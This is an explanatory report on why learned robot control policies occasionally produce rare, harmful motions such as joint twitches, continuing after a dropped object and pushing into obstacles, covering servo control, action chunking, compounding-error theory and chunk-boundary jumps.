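# Why learned robot policies make rare, strange action errors: twitches, missed slips and pushing into obstacles

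## How a learned policy moves a robot, and what a long-tail action error is

A learned robot policy is a function, almost always a neural network, that takes in what a robot senses and outputs the motion it should make next. Engineers train the policy instead of writing its rules, either on recordings of people steering the robot through a task or by letting it try the task many times. Robots with such policies fold clothes, make coffee and load parts onto conveyors, and most of the time they move sensibly. Occasionally, though, a joint jerks for no visible reason, the arm carries on with an empty gripper, or the hand pushes against something that will not move. These errors can damage the robot or whatever it touches, and they arise partly from how the system turns camera images into motor commands.

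### From camera image to motor torque

Each cycle starts with an observation, which consists of one or more camera images and, in most systems, proprioception (the robot's readings of its own state, such as joint angles and gripper opening). Many policies also take a written instruction. The network turns these inputs into a short list of numbers. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026), a survey that compares robot control with the nervous system, found that in nearly all current work these numbers specify a position, either as an angle for each joint or as a pose (place and orientation) for the end-effector, the hand or tool at the tip of the arm. The policy issues these targets 5 to 50 times a second.

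A position does not turn a motor. That job falls to the servo, a fast, fixed controller underneath the policy, which runs at up to 1,000 cycles a second. In its common form it computes

torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) + Kd × (target velocity − measured velocity)

where Kp is the stiffness and Kd the damping. A still faster loop then regulates the motor current until the motor delivers that torque. Franka Robotics' *Overview* of the control interface for its research arms gives the same order of speed: a computer can send commands and receive joint measurements at 1 kHz.

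Engineers usually set Kp and Kd once, and the policy cannot change them. The policy therefore does not directly control how hard the arm pushes, and Zhang and Deng point out that the conversion from target to torque appears in neither its output nor its observations. The formula also implies that an arm held back by an obstacle pushes harder the further its target moves away.

The policy runs much more slowly than the joint servos, and the gap is widest for vision-language-action models (VLAs), policies built on a network already trained on images and text. Zhang and Deng put one forward pass of a VLA, the computation from observation to action, at 50 to 300 ms, while joint servos need a new target at least every 20 ms. In *Beyond LLM Serving*, Jung, Moon and colleagues (2026) timed four VLAs at 117 to 396 ms on a desktop graphics card and 304 to 2,603 ms on a slower chip small enough to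 fit on the robot.

Action chunks bridge the difference. From one observation, the policy predicts a sequence of future targets, typically covering half a second to two seconds, and the robot executes some or all of them before switching to the next chunk. LingBot-VLA 2.0, one of the models in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), predicts fifty actions per chunk, of which the robot executes ten. While the policy computes the next chunk, the robot can either hold still (synchronous execution) or continue with the remaining actions from the old one (asynchronous execution).

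Either way, the robot acts on old information. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the average age of the observation behind each executed action as (H − 1)/2 + L control steps, where H is the number of actions executed per chunk and L is the inference delay, the time taken to compute a chunk. The formula holds for synchronous execution and for asynchronous execution that requests each new chunk as late as possible. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) gives an inference time of 150 ms, or three 50 ms steps, for π0.5, a widely used VLA. If the robot executes ten actions per chunk, the average action is then based on an observation 7.5 steps, or 375 ms, old.

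This delay hardly matters for a cup standing on a table, but it can matter a great deal for a moving target. In simulation, with the target moving at 0.1 m/s, Wen and colleagues found that a delay of 100 ms cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% on another. Sending commands more often does not fix this, because they may all come from the same old image. For this reason, *ScaleVLA* (2026), which describes a VLA with 552 billion parameters that delivers 4.6 chunks a second, recommends reporting the age of the observation at execution.

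The policy takes no new observation during the executed part of a chunk. If someone bumps the arm or the object moves, only the servo responds, and it holds the commanded positions even if they no longer make sense. Nothing forces a new chunk to continue smoothly from the old one either, which is one source of sudden jumps.

### How training shapes the command

Most manipulation policies come from imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. An operator steers the robot, the system logs every observation and every action, and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the log. In the plainest version, behavior cloning, training minimizes

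loss = − average over demonstrations of Σ log π(aₜ | observations up to t, instruction)

where π(aₜ | …) is the probability that the policy assigns to the action the operator took at step t. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, note that most VLAs learn this way, often from very large pools of data; the Open X-Embodiment collection holds about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. Nothing in the sum measures contact force, distance to an obstacle or the cost of a broken gearbox. A wrong action counts by how improbable the policy made the right one, whatever it would have done to the robot.

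In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a numerical reward instead of a log. It tries the task, and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. Developers increasingly use this method to refine a policy that first learned by imitation. *KinetIQ Ascend*, from the robot maker Humanoid, reports that reinforcement learning raised success from 80% to 98% at picking items from a cluttered tote. The designer can include a penalty for hard contact in the reward. Whether the policy learns to avoid hard contact depends on whether that penalty is included and whether such contact ever came up in the trials.

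Policies also differ in the last part of the network, the action head, which turns an internal representation into numbers for the robot. The simplest kind, direct regression, computes the whole chunk in one pass. Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* that training it with squared error pulls the output toward the average of the demonstrated actions, which may be an action nobody demonstrated. For example, if half the operators steered the robot to the left of a bottle and half to the right, the average path would hit the bottle.

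A discrete head divides each coordinate's range into bins and picks one the way a language model picks a word. Most of Yi and colleagues' experiments used 512 bins per coordinate. Some VLAs pick the bins one after another, which is slow. Jung and colleagues found that the later picks took 141 of the 210 ms that OpenVLA, an open model, takes to produce one seven-number action. Picking all the bins at once is faster, but the choices can then conflict, with one coordinate suited to the left-hand path and the next to the right-hand one.

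Diffusion and flow matching start from random numbers and refine them into a chunk over several passes, typically four to ten. They can represent both ways round the bottle without averaging them. Because they start from noise, two runs on the same image can return different motions. Yi and colleagues found that neither continuous nor discrete actions clearly performed better. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, flow matching succeeded in 52.7% of attempts with continuous actions and 53.9% with actions divided into bins, compared with 38.8% for direct regression.

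### Absolute and delta commands

A position target can be absolute or a delta. If a joint is at 30 degrees and should move to 32, the absolute command is "32 degrees" and the delta command is "2 degrees further".

With absolute commands, if the network outputs 62 instead of 32, the servo's target is thirty degrees off until the next correct command. Developers often scale delta commands to small steps, so one bad command moves the target only a little, but the offset stays until later steps make up for it. Zhang and Deng say that absolute targets keep errors from accumulating, and warn that with deltas any lag or slip shifts every later target.

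*Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared absolute and delta commands in more than 13,000 runs on real robots, and deltas performed better. For a regression policy commanding the end-effector of a single arm, the average progress score was 69.0 with absolute commands and 89.6 with deltas. The result depends on what each delta is measured from. If every target in a chunk builds on the one before it, an early mistake shifts all later targets, and the worst-case error grows to about (2k + 1)/π times the prediction error for a chunk of k steps, or roughly 32 times for k = 50. If every target is measured from the robot's position at the start of the chunk, the factor is 1. The paper used this second kind of delta, which other researchers call relative actions, so its result does not contradict the warning about accumulation.

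The advantage also does not hold everywhere. In *EigenDEXplore* (2026), a study of policies for dexterous hands, delta policies that added each step to the previous target performed as well as absolute policies in one training set-up and much worse in another.

### The checks a policy does not contain

A conventional industrial robot runs a program in which an engineer specifies the arm's path, its speed and the space it must stay inside. Planning software can check that path against a model of the surroundings before the robot moves. The controller adds further limits. Hyundai Robotics' *Safety Function Manual for Collaborative Robot* describes functions that keep the tool and elbow within a set space and restrict the tool's orientation.

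Research arms also enforce numerical limits. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* requires every commanded joint motion to stay within bounds on position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. On the Franka Research 3, the first joint may turn at up to 2.62 radians a second in mid-range. When the joint is 0.1 radian (about six degrees) from the end of its travel, the maker's formula allows only about 0.44 radians a second in that direction. A command that violates a condition the specification lists as necessary aborts the motion.

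A learned policy includes none of this. Its last layer outputs numbers, and no step inside the network compares them with a joint range, a speed limit or the position of a table. The policy may have learned to avoid obstacles from operators who avoided them, but it doesn't check each action for collisions. The arm's built-in limits still apply, but they cover only its own motion, so it can hit a shelf without exceeding any of them.

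*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) measured how often π0.5 avoids collisions on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark for collision avoidance. The policy avoided them in 23.1% of runs on its own, and in 91.2% with a filter that checked the whole arm against a map of the obstacles and altered unsafe commands. According to *LAGO Policy* (2026), collision avoidance for learned policies often comes from a safeguard like this, added at run time.

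Simpler protections are often optional as well. Franka Robotics' *Class Robot* documentation lists a library function that limits how fast commands may change. The function is off by default, and the documentation warns that it could distort the motion. Trossen Robotics' *Teleoperation* guide recommends capping the size of each commanded move for a first session, but says the cap may make motion less smooth. A team that wants a collision check, a force limit, a check that the gripper still holds something or a check that the camera image is fresh has to build it or switch it on.

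### What counts as a long-tail action error

A long-tail action error is a wrong command that is rare, per step or per task, and that can cause harm out of proportion to its frequency. A command that comes once in many thousands and strips a gear qualifies. A gripper that misses a sponge every third try does not, because the error is common and does little harm, and neither does a wrist that trembles slightly once a week, because the tremble is rare but harmless. At 20 commands a second, a robot issues 72,000 an hour, so an error with a one-in-a-million chance per command would occur about once every fourteen hours of motion.

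In this report, "long tail" refers to rare action errors. *Beyond the Majority* (2026) instead uses the term for training data in which a few tasks have many demonstrations and most have few. Scarce data may well cause rare errors.

Ordinary task failures look different from these rare errors. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, tested four policies on two-armed household tasks. The best of them, π0, succeeded in 72.3% of attempts under familiar conditions. Typical failures were grasps that missed by less than a centimeter, objects released too early, and slow drifts off course. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) found much the same in a simulated household, where reviewers marked failures as clumsy picking or placing more than six times as often as falls. After such failures, the robot usually just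 has to try again.

In a hardware fault, the policy's command may be right but the machine fails to carry it out. Such a fault can also lead to errors by the policy itself. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) describes experiments that locked a joint for a while and then released it. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy finished the task, even though the joint was working again. The fault had moved the robot into positions from which the policy gave poor commands.

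Attackers can cause action errors deliberately. Li and colleagues list attacks that use poisoned training data, printed patches that mislead the camera, and instructions worded to get round a model's restrictions. The resulting motion may be identical to an accidental error, but an attacker can choose when it happens and repeat it, so how often it happens in normal use is a poor measure of the risk.

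### Why the errors look strange

A person would seldom make these mistakes, partly because of a physical reflex. When a glass starts to slip, touch triggers a tighter grip within about 75 ms, before vision could correct anything, according to Zhang and Deng. A robot under position control has no such reflex unless someone builds one, so it can go on moving to place a glass it no longer holds, with every joint exactly where the policy commanded.

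An onlooker also can't predict much from the motion beforehand. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) explains that a small change in the surroundings, which a person might not notice, can take a policy outside the conditions it handles reliably, and that it may then fail abruptly. The policy computes each chunk of actions afresh, so a second of smooth movement is only weak evidence that the next second will be smooth. This applies most to sudden, erratic motion. Agia separately treats failures in which a robot stalls or drifts without making progress, which leave an observer more time.

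The simplest case is the twitch, a jump in the commanded position that the servo follows. For example, an arm carrying a full cup of coffee across a table might snap its wrist a few degrees to one side and back, spilling the coffee. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, an account by an entrant in a household robotics challenge, describes an early policy that mostly jittered in place, with "the occasional violent jerk". That policy performed badly throughout, but a twitch is harder to deal with in a policy that otherwise works.

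After a sensor fault, the policy acts on a false observation. If the camera freezes while a box moves along a conveyor, the arm reaches smoothly and at full speed for the place where the box was in the last frame.

A policy may carry on after a slip even when its observations are accurate. For example, if a bottle drops out of the gripper halfway to a bin, the arm may complete the trip, open the empty gripper over the bin and go back for the next bottle.

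A robot can push into an obstacle because its policy misreads the scene. The same challenge entrant saw a robot that was already halfway through an open doorway start the door-opening motion and collide. In other cases, the obstacle is just in the robot's path. *VLSA* (2025) reports that VLAs "blindly execute nominal actions" and knock into the objects around them.

The last error can happen without an obstacle. An arm reaches for something on a high shelf with its elbow almost straight. The next targets are slightly beyond the elbow's range, and the arm speeds up toward the joint's limit.

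## Why small prediction errors can grow during execution

A policy can reproduce the demonstrated actions almost perfectly and still leave the demonstrated path once it controls the robot. Its training observations all come from runs that a person steered, but during execution each observation depends on the policy's own earlier commands. A slightly wrong command moves the robot into a state that the training data covers less well, so the next prediction may be slightly worse. Researchers call this growth of small errors compounding error.

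A low error on the demonstrations therefore does not guarantee a successful run. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot encounters during execution. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie trained a policy in simulation whose deviation during execution rose even as its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling.

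### A worked example

Suppose a gripper should move along a straight line, and let x be its sideways offset from that line in millimeters. At each step the command u shifts the gripper, so that

next x = x + u

The expert who gives the demonstrations uses u = −0.05x, which removes 5% of the offset at every step. The learned policy has the wrong sign and uses u = +0.05x.

As long as the offset stays within 1 mm, the two commands differ by at most 0.1 mm. The average difference is smaller because the expert's corrections keep bringing the gripper back to the line. Over a 100-step demonstration that starts 1 mm off, the average is 0.02 mm, so by this measure the policy copies the expert very well.

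The table shows the offset in millimeters when each policy runs on its own. It includes another learner, with u = −0.15x, whose commands differ from the expert's by the same amount as the first learner's.

| Step | Expert (−0.05x) | Learner (+0.05x) | Other learner (−0.15x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.28 | 3.4 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 11.5 | under 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 131 | under 0.001 |

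At 20 commands a second, the first learner is 13 cm off the line after five seconds, while the other returns to the line faster than the expert does. Both have the same training error because a squared-error loss doesn't distinguish a command that is too strong from one that points the wrong way.

### The early bound for discrete actions

The foundational result on this problem is milder than the example suggests. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) summarizes Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell's 2010 result as showing that the expected cost of a cloned policy grows with the square of the task length. The result is an upper limit, and it follows from a short counting argument.

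Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and ε is the average probability per step that the policy picks a different action from the expert in a state the expert visits. A run then contains about εT mismatches. At worst, each mismatch leads to the full penalty at every remaining step, of which there are at most T, so the extra penalty is at most εT². With ε = 0.0001, this limit equals the full penalty for one step in a 100-step task and for 100 steps in a 1,000-step task.

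The count works only if the policy can match the expert's action exactly most of the time. That is realistic when the policy chooses from a fixed list, such as moves on a chessboard, but not when it chooses continuous values, such as joint angles. In an example from Simchowitz and colleagues, a curve learned from n noise-free points on a smooth curve can come within about 1/n of the true one and still equal it almost nowhere. The probability of a mismatch is then 1, and the limit becomes T², which is too large to rule anything out. Dividing each coordinate into bins, as discrete action heads do, makes exact matches possible again, but it leaves a rounding error that can also compound.

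### Exponential growth in a stable system

For continuous actions, Simchowitz and colleagues proved a much worse result under conditions that look favorable. They assume the motion is strongly stable, both without feedback and with the expert in control. If two runs start in different places and receive the same commands, the gap between them shrinks exponentially, and the effect of any single disturbance fades in the same way. The worked example lacks this property, because its 1 mm offset would remain forever if no command were given. The theorem therefore applies even when a deviation would disappear if the policy did not respond to it.

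The expert is deterministic and smooth, so a slightly different state leads to a slightly different command. The learner has only n demonstrations. It can't practice on the robot or get more demonstrations from the expert, and it has no model of how the robot moves. The imitator it produces is also smooth and responds only to the current state. The imitator may add random noise to its commands, but the noise must have the same distribution in every state.

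Simchowitz and colleagues constructed tasks that meet all these conditions, and in which the error on the expert's own states, ε, shrinks toward zero as the number of demonstrations grows. For every training method that produces such an imitator, at least one of these tasks has an execution error of at least

constant × min(1.05^T × ε, cap)

where the cap depends on how smooth the imitator is. The factor 1.05^T is about 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. A cleverer training method doesn't help. The result covers behavior cloning, and it also covers offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded actions and rewards without trying anything new.

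If the motion is unstable without the expert, the factor rises to 2^T, and this holds without the restrictions on the imitator. Even a policy with memory, randomness or abrupt changes can't avoid the growth if it learns only from the expert's runs.

### Two systems with identical demonstrations

The proof uses two systems that produce the same demonstrations but need opposite corrections. Each system has a position y along a line, a sideways offset x, and its own expert. In this part of the task, the demonstrations stay exactly on the line, where x = 0. There the two systems respond identically and their experts issue identical commands, so one can't tell from the data which system the robot belongs to or how the expert would correct a sideways offset.

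In the first system, x would grow on its own, but a coupling with y keeps the motion as a whole stable. The expert's command on the line happens to cancel that coupling. A policy that copies this command cancels it too, and the sideways motion then depends only on the policy's own response to x. Call that response g, so that the policy adds gx to its sideways command. The offset then changes as follows:

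first system: next x = (1 + μ + g) × x

second system: next x = (−1 + μ/4 + g) × x

Here μ is a small positive constant. The offset shrinks in the first system only if g is below −μ, and in the second only if g is above −μ/4, so no value of g works for both. With μ = 1/8, the best compromise still lets the offset grow by about 4.7% per step in each system. Close to the line, a smooth policy behaves almost like a fixed g, so the same conflict arises.

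The growth also needs an initial error. Some demonstrations start in a separate region, where the expert's command follows a curved function that the learner can only approximate. The expert moves from there exactly onto the line, but the learner lands slightly beside it, and this sideways error then grows. A policy that issued no commands would leave both systems stable, but it would not imitate the expert.

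Simchowitz and colleagues ran several policies on this construction. Plain behavior cloning drifted badly. A diffusion policy did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions helped further. Purely random commands caused larger errors at first, but these errors did not accumulate. By the end, the random commands had done better than every learned policy.

### Policies and data that escape the theorem

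The proof fails if any of the restrictions on the imitator is removed. Simchowitz and colleagues show this with a simplified system that multiplies the offset by ρ or −ρ at each step, where ρ is slightly above 1 and the learner does not know the sign. A policy that depends on time as well as state can alternate between the two possible corrections and soon bring the offset to zero. A policy that remembers its earlier moves can work out the sign, and one that switches abruptly between corrections as the offset changes size can succeed without memory.

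Randomness can also keep most errors from growing, though a few still become large. Suppose the policy picks one of the two corrections by a coin flip at each step. With probability one half, the offset becomes zero and stays there. Otherwise it is multiplied by 2ρ. With ρ = 1.05, nearly every run ends with zero offset, but about one in a thousand gets ten wrong flips in a row, which turns an initial offset of 0.1 mm into 167 mm. More generally, Simchowitz and colleagues found that smooth policies with state-dependent randomness can still suffer large errors on the hard construction, but only with low probability.

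The training data can also limit how fast errors grow. If the demonstrations spread out around the path instead of lying exactly on it, and the expert's corrections keep the motion stable, the execution error of ordinary behavior cloning grows at most in proportion to the task length, apart from constants that depend on the system.

Many current robot policies do not meet the theorem's restrictions. Most execute actions in chunks, and many generate those chunks from random noise, with a spread that can differ from state to state. The exponential lower limit for stable systems therefore does not apply to them as it stands, though their errors can still compound.

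### Why executing chunks can help

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) showed why a robot may do better if it ignores new measurements for a short while. Control engineers usually distrust commands that do this.

The argument requires a system that settles by itself, such as a servo tracking position targets can provide. If two arms start a few millimeters apart and receive the same targets, they end up in nearly the same place. A policy that responds at every step can undo this convergence, as the sideways correction in the proof did. A policy that predicts a chunk of actions may also overreact to a deviation, but it can't respond again until the chunk ends, so the effect has time to fade before the next observation.

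The effect fades only if chunks predicted from two nearby positions also end in nearly the same commands, which Zhang and colleagues assume. The chunk must also be long enough, but the required length grows only with the logarithm of how strongly the policy and the system respond to a deviation. When these conditions hold, the execution error is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task lasts. Predicting a long chunk and executing only its first action doesn't help, because the policy then responds at every step again.

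Zhang and colleagues tested this on a system built from the first of the proof's two systems, with μ = 1/8. They trained policies with chunks of 1 to 16 actions on 100 demonstrations of 64 steps each. Every policy reached a training error of at most 10⁻⁶. Errors still grew rapidly with frequent feedback, and longer chunks suppressed them.

The next experiment used Tool Hang, a difficult simulated task in which an arm assembles a small frame and hangs a tool on it. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate. Human habits could not explain this result, because the demonstrator was itself a trained policy with no randomness and full information about the scene. Very long chunks lowered the success rate again, because a chunk of 32 actions takes about a second and a half to execute, which delays any response to a surprise.

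Chunking made performance far worse on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with no position controller to stabilize it. The benefit therefore comes from combining chunking with a position controller.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, measured the effect on a wider set of simulated tasks, with policies trained on human demonstrations. They also tested a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation several steps old. The table gives success rates at the best chunk length and the best delay.

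| Task | One action at a time | Chunks | Delayed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| Libero-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% |
| Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

The delayed policy makes as many decisions as the ordinary one, so its success can't come from making fewer decisions. Lazzati and colleagues explain that less error has built up by the time of an older observation, so it resembles the training data more closely. In their worst-case analysis, the error of a policy that responds at every step can grow as 2^T over T steps. With either chunks or a delay of k steps, the limit is (k + 1)^(T/k). For 100 steps and k = 10, these factors are about 10^30 and 26 billion. Both are far too large to predict how a real arm moves, so they are useful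 only for comparing the methods.

On Tool Hang, the delay recovered only half of the benefit. Lazzati and colleagues attribute most of the rest to a kind of averaging. A chunking policy learns to predict the same action from observations of many different ages, and using all these predictions makes it more robust, much as using several separately trained models would. When they picked the observation's age at random at every step, success rose to 71.8%, close to the success rate with chunks.

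### Corrections and noise in the demonstrations

Chunking doesn't change the demonstrations. The older remedy, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011 as DAgger (short for data aggregation), is to collect data in the states that the learned policy actually reaches. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle: run the learned policy, ask the expert for the right action in each state the policy visited, add these answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

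In the worked example, the faulty learner would soon be 10 mm from the line. There the expert would command −0.5 mm where the learner commands +0.5 mm, an error that would be hard to miss in training. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that the errors of imitating policies depended strongly on task length for behavior cloning and less strongly for DAgger, although DAgger's corrections take expert time in every round. The paper suggests that errors may grow mainly because the policy cannot represent the expert's behavior, rather than because demonstrations are scarce. If so, more demonstrations of the same kind would not remove the growth.

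Zhang and colleagues propose a method that needs only one round of data collection. While the expert demonstrates, the system adds a small random disturbance to each command before the robot executes it. The log records the expert's intended command, without the disturbance. Because the disturbances keep pushing the robot slightly off course, the data includes examples of the expert bringing it back.

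In the worked example, suppose random pushes with a standard deviation of 1 mm hit the gripper at every step. The expert would then typically be about 3 mm off the line. The faulty learner's commands would differ from the expert's by about 0.26 mm on average, compared with 0.02 mm without the pushes, so the wrong sign would now noticeably increase the training loss.

If the log records the disturbed commands, the policy learns the noise. Zhang and colleagues found this catastrophic on HalfCheetah with large disturbances, whereas recording the intended commands improved performance. Some of the demonstrations should also be free of noise. With noise in all of them, the robot may hardly ever pass through the states of an undisturbed run, and the policy can be wrong in those states. For smooth systems that the expert keeps stable, an equal mix of noisy and noise-free demonstrations limits the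 execution error to a multiple of the training error, and that multiple grows only in proportion to task length. The noise needs no special design, because the directions in which it pushes the robot furthest are also those in which policy errors grow fastest.

In 300-step runs on HalfCheetah, policies trained on noisy demonstrations performed as well as those trained with DAgger or with DART, which adapts the noise to the learned policy's errors. Each result came from five trained policies, each tested 100 times. On a simulated humanoid, simple noise was more reliable than either method. It also helped on Tool Hang with only 50 demonstrations. But it is poorly suited to long chunks, because a policy can't predict the expert's corrections to disturbances that haven't happened yet. Zhang and colleagues add that random disturbances may be undesirable for very delicate work with a real hand.

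### How much of real failure this explains

The theorems show that errors can grow, but they don't show that this growth is the main problem on ordinary tasks. Zeng and colleagues tested this on a simulated furniture task, in which a robot screws a leg into a tabletop. Their scripted demonstrator chose each action using only information the policy could also observe. With 100 demonstrations, the policy did best when it executed actions in chunks of four, which fits the view that chunking limits compounding error. With 200 or more, it did best when it responded at every step. Three rounds of a DAgger variant, each with 40 corrections, changed the best chunk length only slightly.

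They conclude that chunks mostly help with human demonstrations for another reason. People pause, hesitate and repeat movements, and a policy with only one or two recent frames has no information about how long a pause has lasted, so it may wait indefinitely or keep starting the same approach. Executing a whole chunk gets it past the pause. Lazzati and colleagues found such pauses in recordings of a drawer task, where the demonstrator stops at the handle before pulling. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the Tool Hang result of Zhang and colleagues reflects a small training set, or an expert that succeeded only about 70% of the time and whose failures were left out of the data.

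Despite this dispute, both studies found that chunks helped at around 100 demonstrations, even without human pauses. Compounding error therefore seems to matter most where data is scarce. Even a large data set can have few examples of some situations, such as an unusual starting position or what happens after a bump.

Trials on real robots rarely separate compounding error from other causes of failure. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) trained policies on 45 demonstrations per task, then moved the objects up to 5 cm and turned them up to 30 degrees. The policies succeeded in only about a fifth to a quarter of runs. They attribute the low success rate to compounding drift, but the failures included grasping the wrong piece of candy, which a simple recognition error could also explain.

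Error growth also depends on the command convention. Lazzati and colleagues note that if the arm reaches each absolute position almost at once, the worst-case error grows with the square of the task length instead of exponentially, and using chunks of k actions reduces it by a further factor of k. A stiff, fast servo with absolute targets comes close to this case. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* also treats the servo's fixed settings as a factor in how prediction errors spread.

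The argument explains gradual drift into unfamiliar states well, and the locked-joint experiments described earlier fit this pattern. But this drift is not always rare. In the tasks that are hard for smooth imitators, errors grow with a fixed probability no matter how many demonstrations there are, so ordinary testing would reveal the problem. Drift becomes a rare error when the state that triggers it is rare, or when the policy's own randomness only occasionally triggers it.

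Gradual drift does not explain a sudden twitch on a familiar path, which needs another cause, such as two successive chunks that do not fit together. In the worked example, the gripper ends up 13 cm off course without one abrupt command, since each is only 5% of the current offset. The theorem assumes that the imitating policies are smooth, and a smooth policy without added noise can't jump while its observations barely change. Drift can still lead to a violent motion later, once the arm is far from anything in the demonstrations, because no training example limits what the policy commands there.

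## Joint twitches and other jumps in the commanded motion

In a twitch, the commanded position, or the velocity or acceleration it implies, changes far more over a step or two than in the surrounding steps, whereas compounding error moves an arm off course gradually. The position jumps if, for example, the target angle changes by three degrees in one step. The velocity jumps if the target moves continuously but suddenly reverses. A jump in acceleration alone is milder and causes a knock because the motor torque has to change at once.

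Some other faults look similar to jumps. In a sustained oscillation, the target swings back and forth many times, and each swing may be small. In slow drift, every command fits the one before it, but the arm ends up centimeters from its path. In a stall, the target hardly moves at all.

### How violent a small mismatch is

Suppose a joint is at rest and the next target is 0.05 radian (about three degrees) away. To get there in one control step of 20 ms, the joint needs

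speed = 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5 rad/s

acceleration = 2.5 / 0.02 = 125 rad/s²

A hand 0.7 m from the joint would move only 3.5 cm, but it would accelerate at almost nine times gravity.

This jump is just within the 2.62 rad/s that the first joint of the Franka Research 3 allows in mid-range. If the joint were already turning at 0.5 rad/s in the same direction, the command would exceed that limit. Near the end of the joint's travel, the limit is much lower, and the same jump would far exceed it. A command within the speed limit can still abort the motion if it exceeds the limits on acceleration or jerk.

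The arm does not follow such a command exactly. With a stiffness of 400 Nm per radian, a gap of 0.05 radian adds 20 Nm of torque at once, and the joint catches up over the following steps. The time allowed for the correction matters more than its size. If the joint speeds up evenly for 100 ms and then slows down evenly for 100 ms, it covers the same 0.05 radian with an acceleration of only 5 rad/s².

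Nomura, Osa and colleagues (2026) report in *Smooth Action Chunking via Movement-Primitive Representations for Imitation Learning* that policies predicting raw action chunks made the arms of ALOHA, a two-armed research robot, vibrate visibly and repeatedly hit their speed limit. In these tests, the limit for each joint was 1.3 times the 99.9th-percentile speed in the demonstrations, plus 0.15 rad/s, so the policies were commanding speeds that the operators almost never used. Each time the limit cut a command short, the arm briefly stalled.

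### Chunks that disagree

The best-studied source of jumps is the switch from one action chunk to the next. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an arm approaching an obstacle. The current chunk leads above the obstacle, but the policy then computes a new chunk that leads below it. Both routes are valid, but by the time the new chunk is ready, the arm is already well above the lower route, and switching requires a very high acceleration. The jump can also cause further errors, because it makes the robot move in a way that was not in the training data.

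Diffusion and flow-matching policies are prone to these jumps because they build every chunk from fresh random numbers. In *SEAM*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the jumps with π0.5 on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tabletop tasks. The policy predicted 50 actions and executed the first 10 before predicting again, so consecutive chunks overlapped by 40 actions that should have agreed. Sometimes the new chunk reversed the direction of motion, and sometimes it kept the direction but started from an offset. Average jerk was 0.195 at the boundaries between chunks and 0.094 elsewhere, in the paper's own units. The simulation waited for each new chunk, so inference delay could not have caused the difference.

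When the robot keeps moving during inference, the boundaries between action chunks still show in its motion. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes a system that switches chunks twice a second. Without correction, the step at a switch was on average 1.9 times as large as the steps within a chunk.

Jumps can occur even when the policy does not have two routes to choose from. *VioLA* (2026) tested a humanoid robot that had been told to stand still, and the policy's internal code for body motion still jumped near chunk switches. In a recording of about five seconds, the largest step in this code was 0.332, and it fell to 0.064 with real-time chunking, a method described below. These values do not translate directly into joint angles.

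Jerk also arises inside a chunk, because nothing makes neighboring targets vary smoothly when a network outputs 50 separate ones. Nomura and colleagues replaced the 50 targets per joint with 10 coefficients. Each coefficient scales a smooth curve, and the curves are added together to give the joint's motion. This cut jerk within chunks by a factor of about ten for a policy that computes its chunk in one pass, and by 2.4 for a diffusion policy. Adjusting the coefficients so that each chunk starts close to the last command further reduced the discontinuity at chunk boundaries by 73–84%. Task success stayed about the same.

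### Actions computed for an earlier state

Inference delay increases the mismatch. Suppose a joint turns at 0.5 rad/s and the policy needs 100 ms to compute a chunk. When the chunk arrives, the joint is 0.05 radian beyond the angle in the observation. If the controller began with the chunk's first action, the target would jump back by 0.05 radian, the mismatch in the calculation above.

Controllers usually avoid this by skipping the actions whose time has passed. But during that time the robot was still following the old chunk, and an ordinary policy generates the new chunk without information about those last old actions. If the skipped actions would have slowed the arm but the old chunk kept it moving, the rest of the new chunk starts from the wrong place.

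The controller must also know how many actions to skip at the start of each new chunk. In *World Action Models in Real Time*, the Motubrain Team (2026) tested a two-armed robot that receives ten commands a second from a model that predicts video and actions together. The delay from camera to command was about eight steps, or 0.8 seconds. If the delay is longer than estimated, the controller starts the new chunk at an action that does not match the arm's position, and the target jumps. The team used the median delay as its estimate, so up to half of all chunks could arrive later than estimated.

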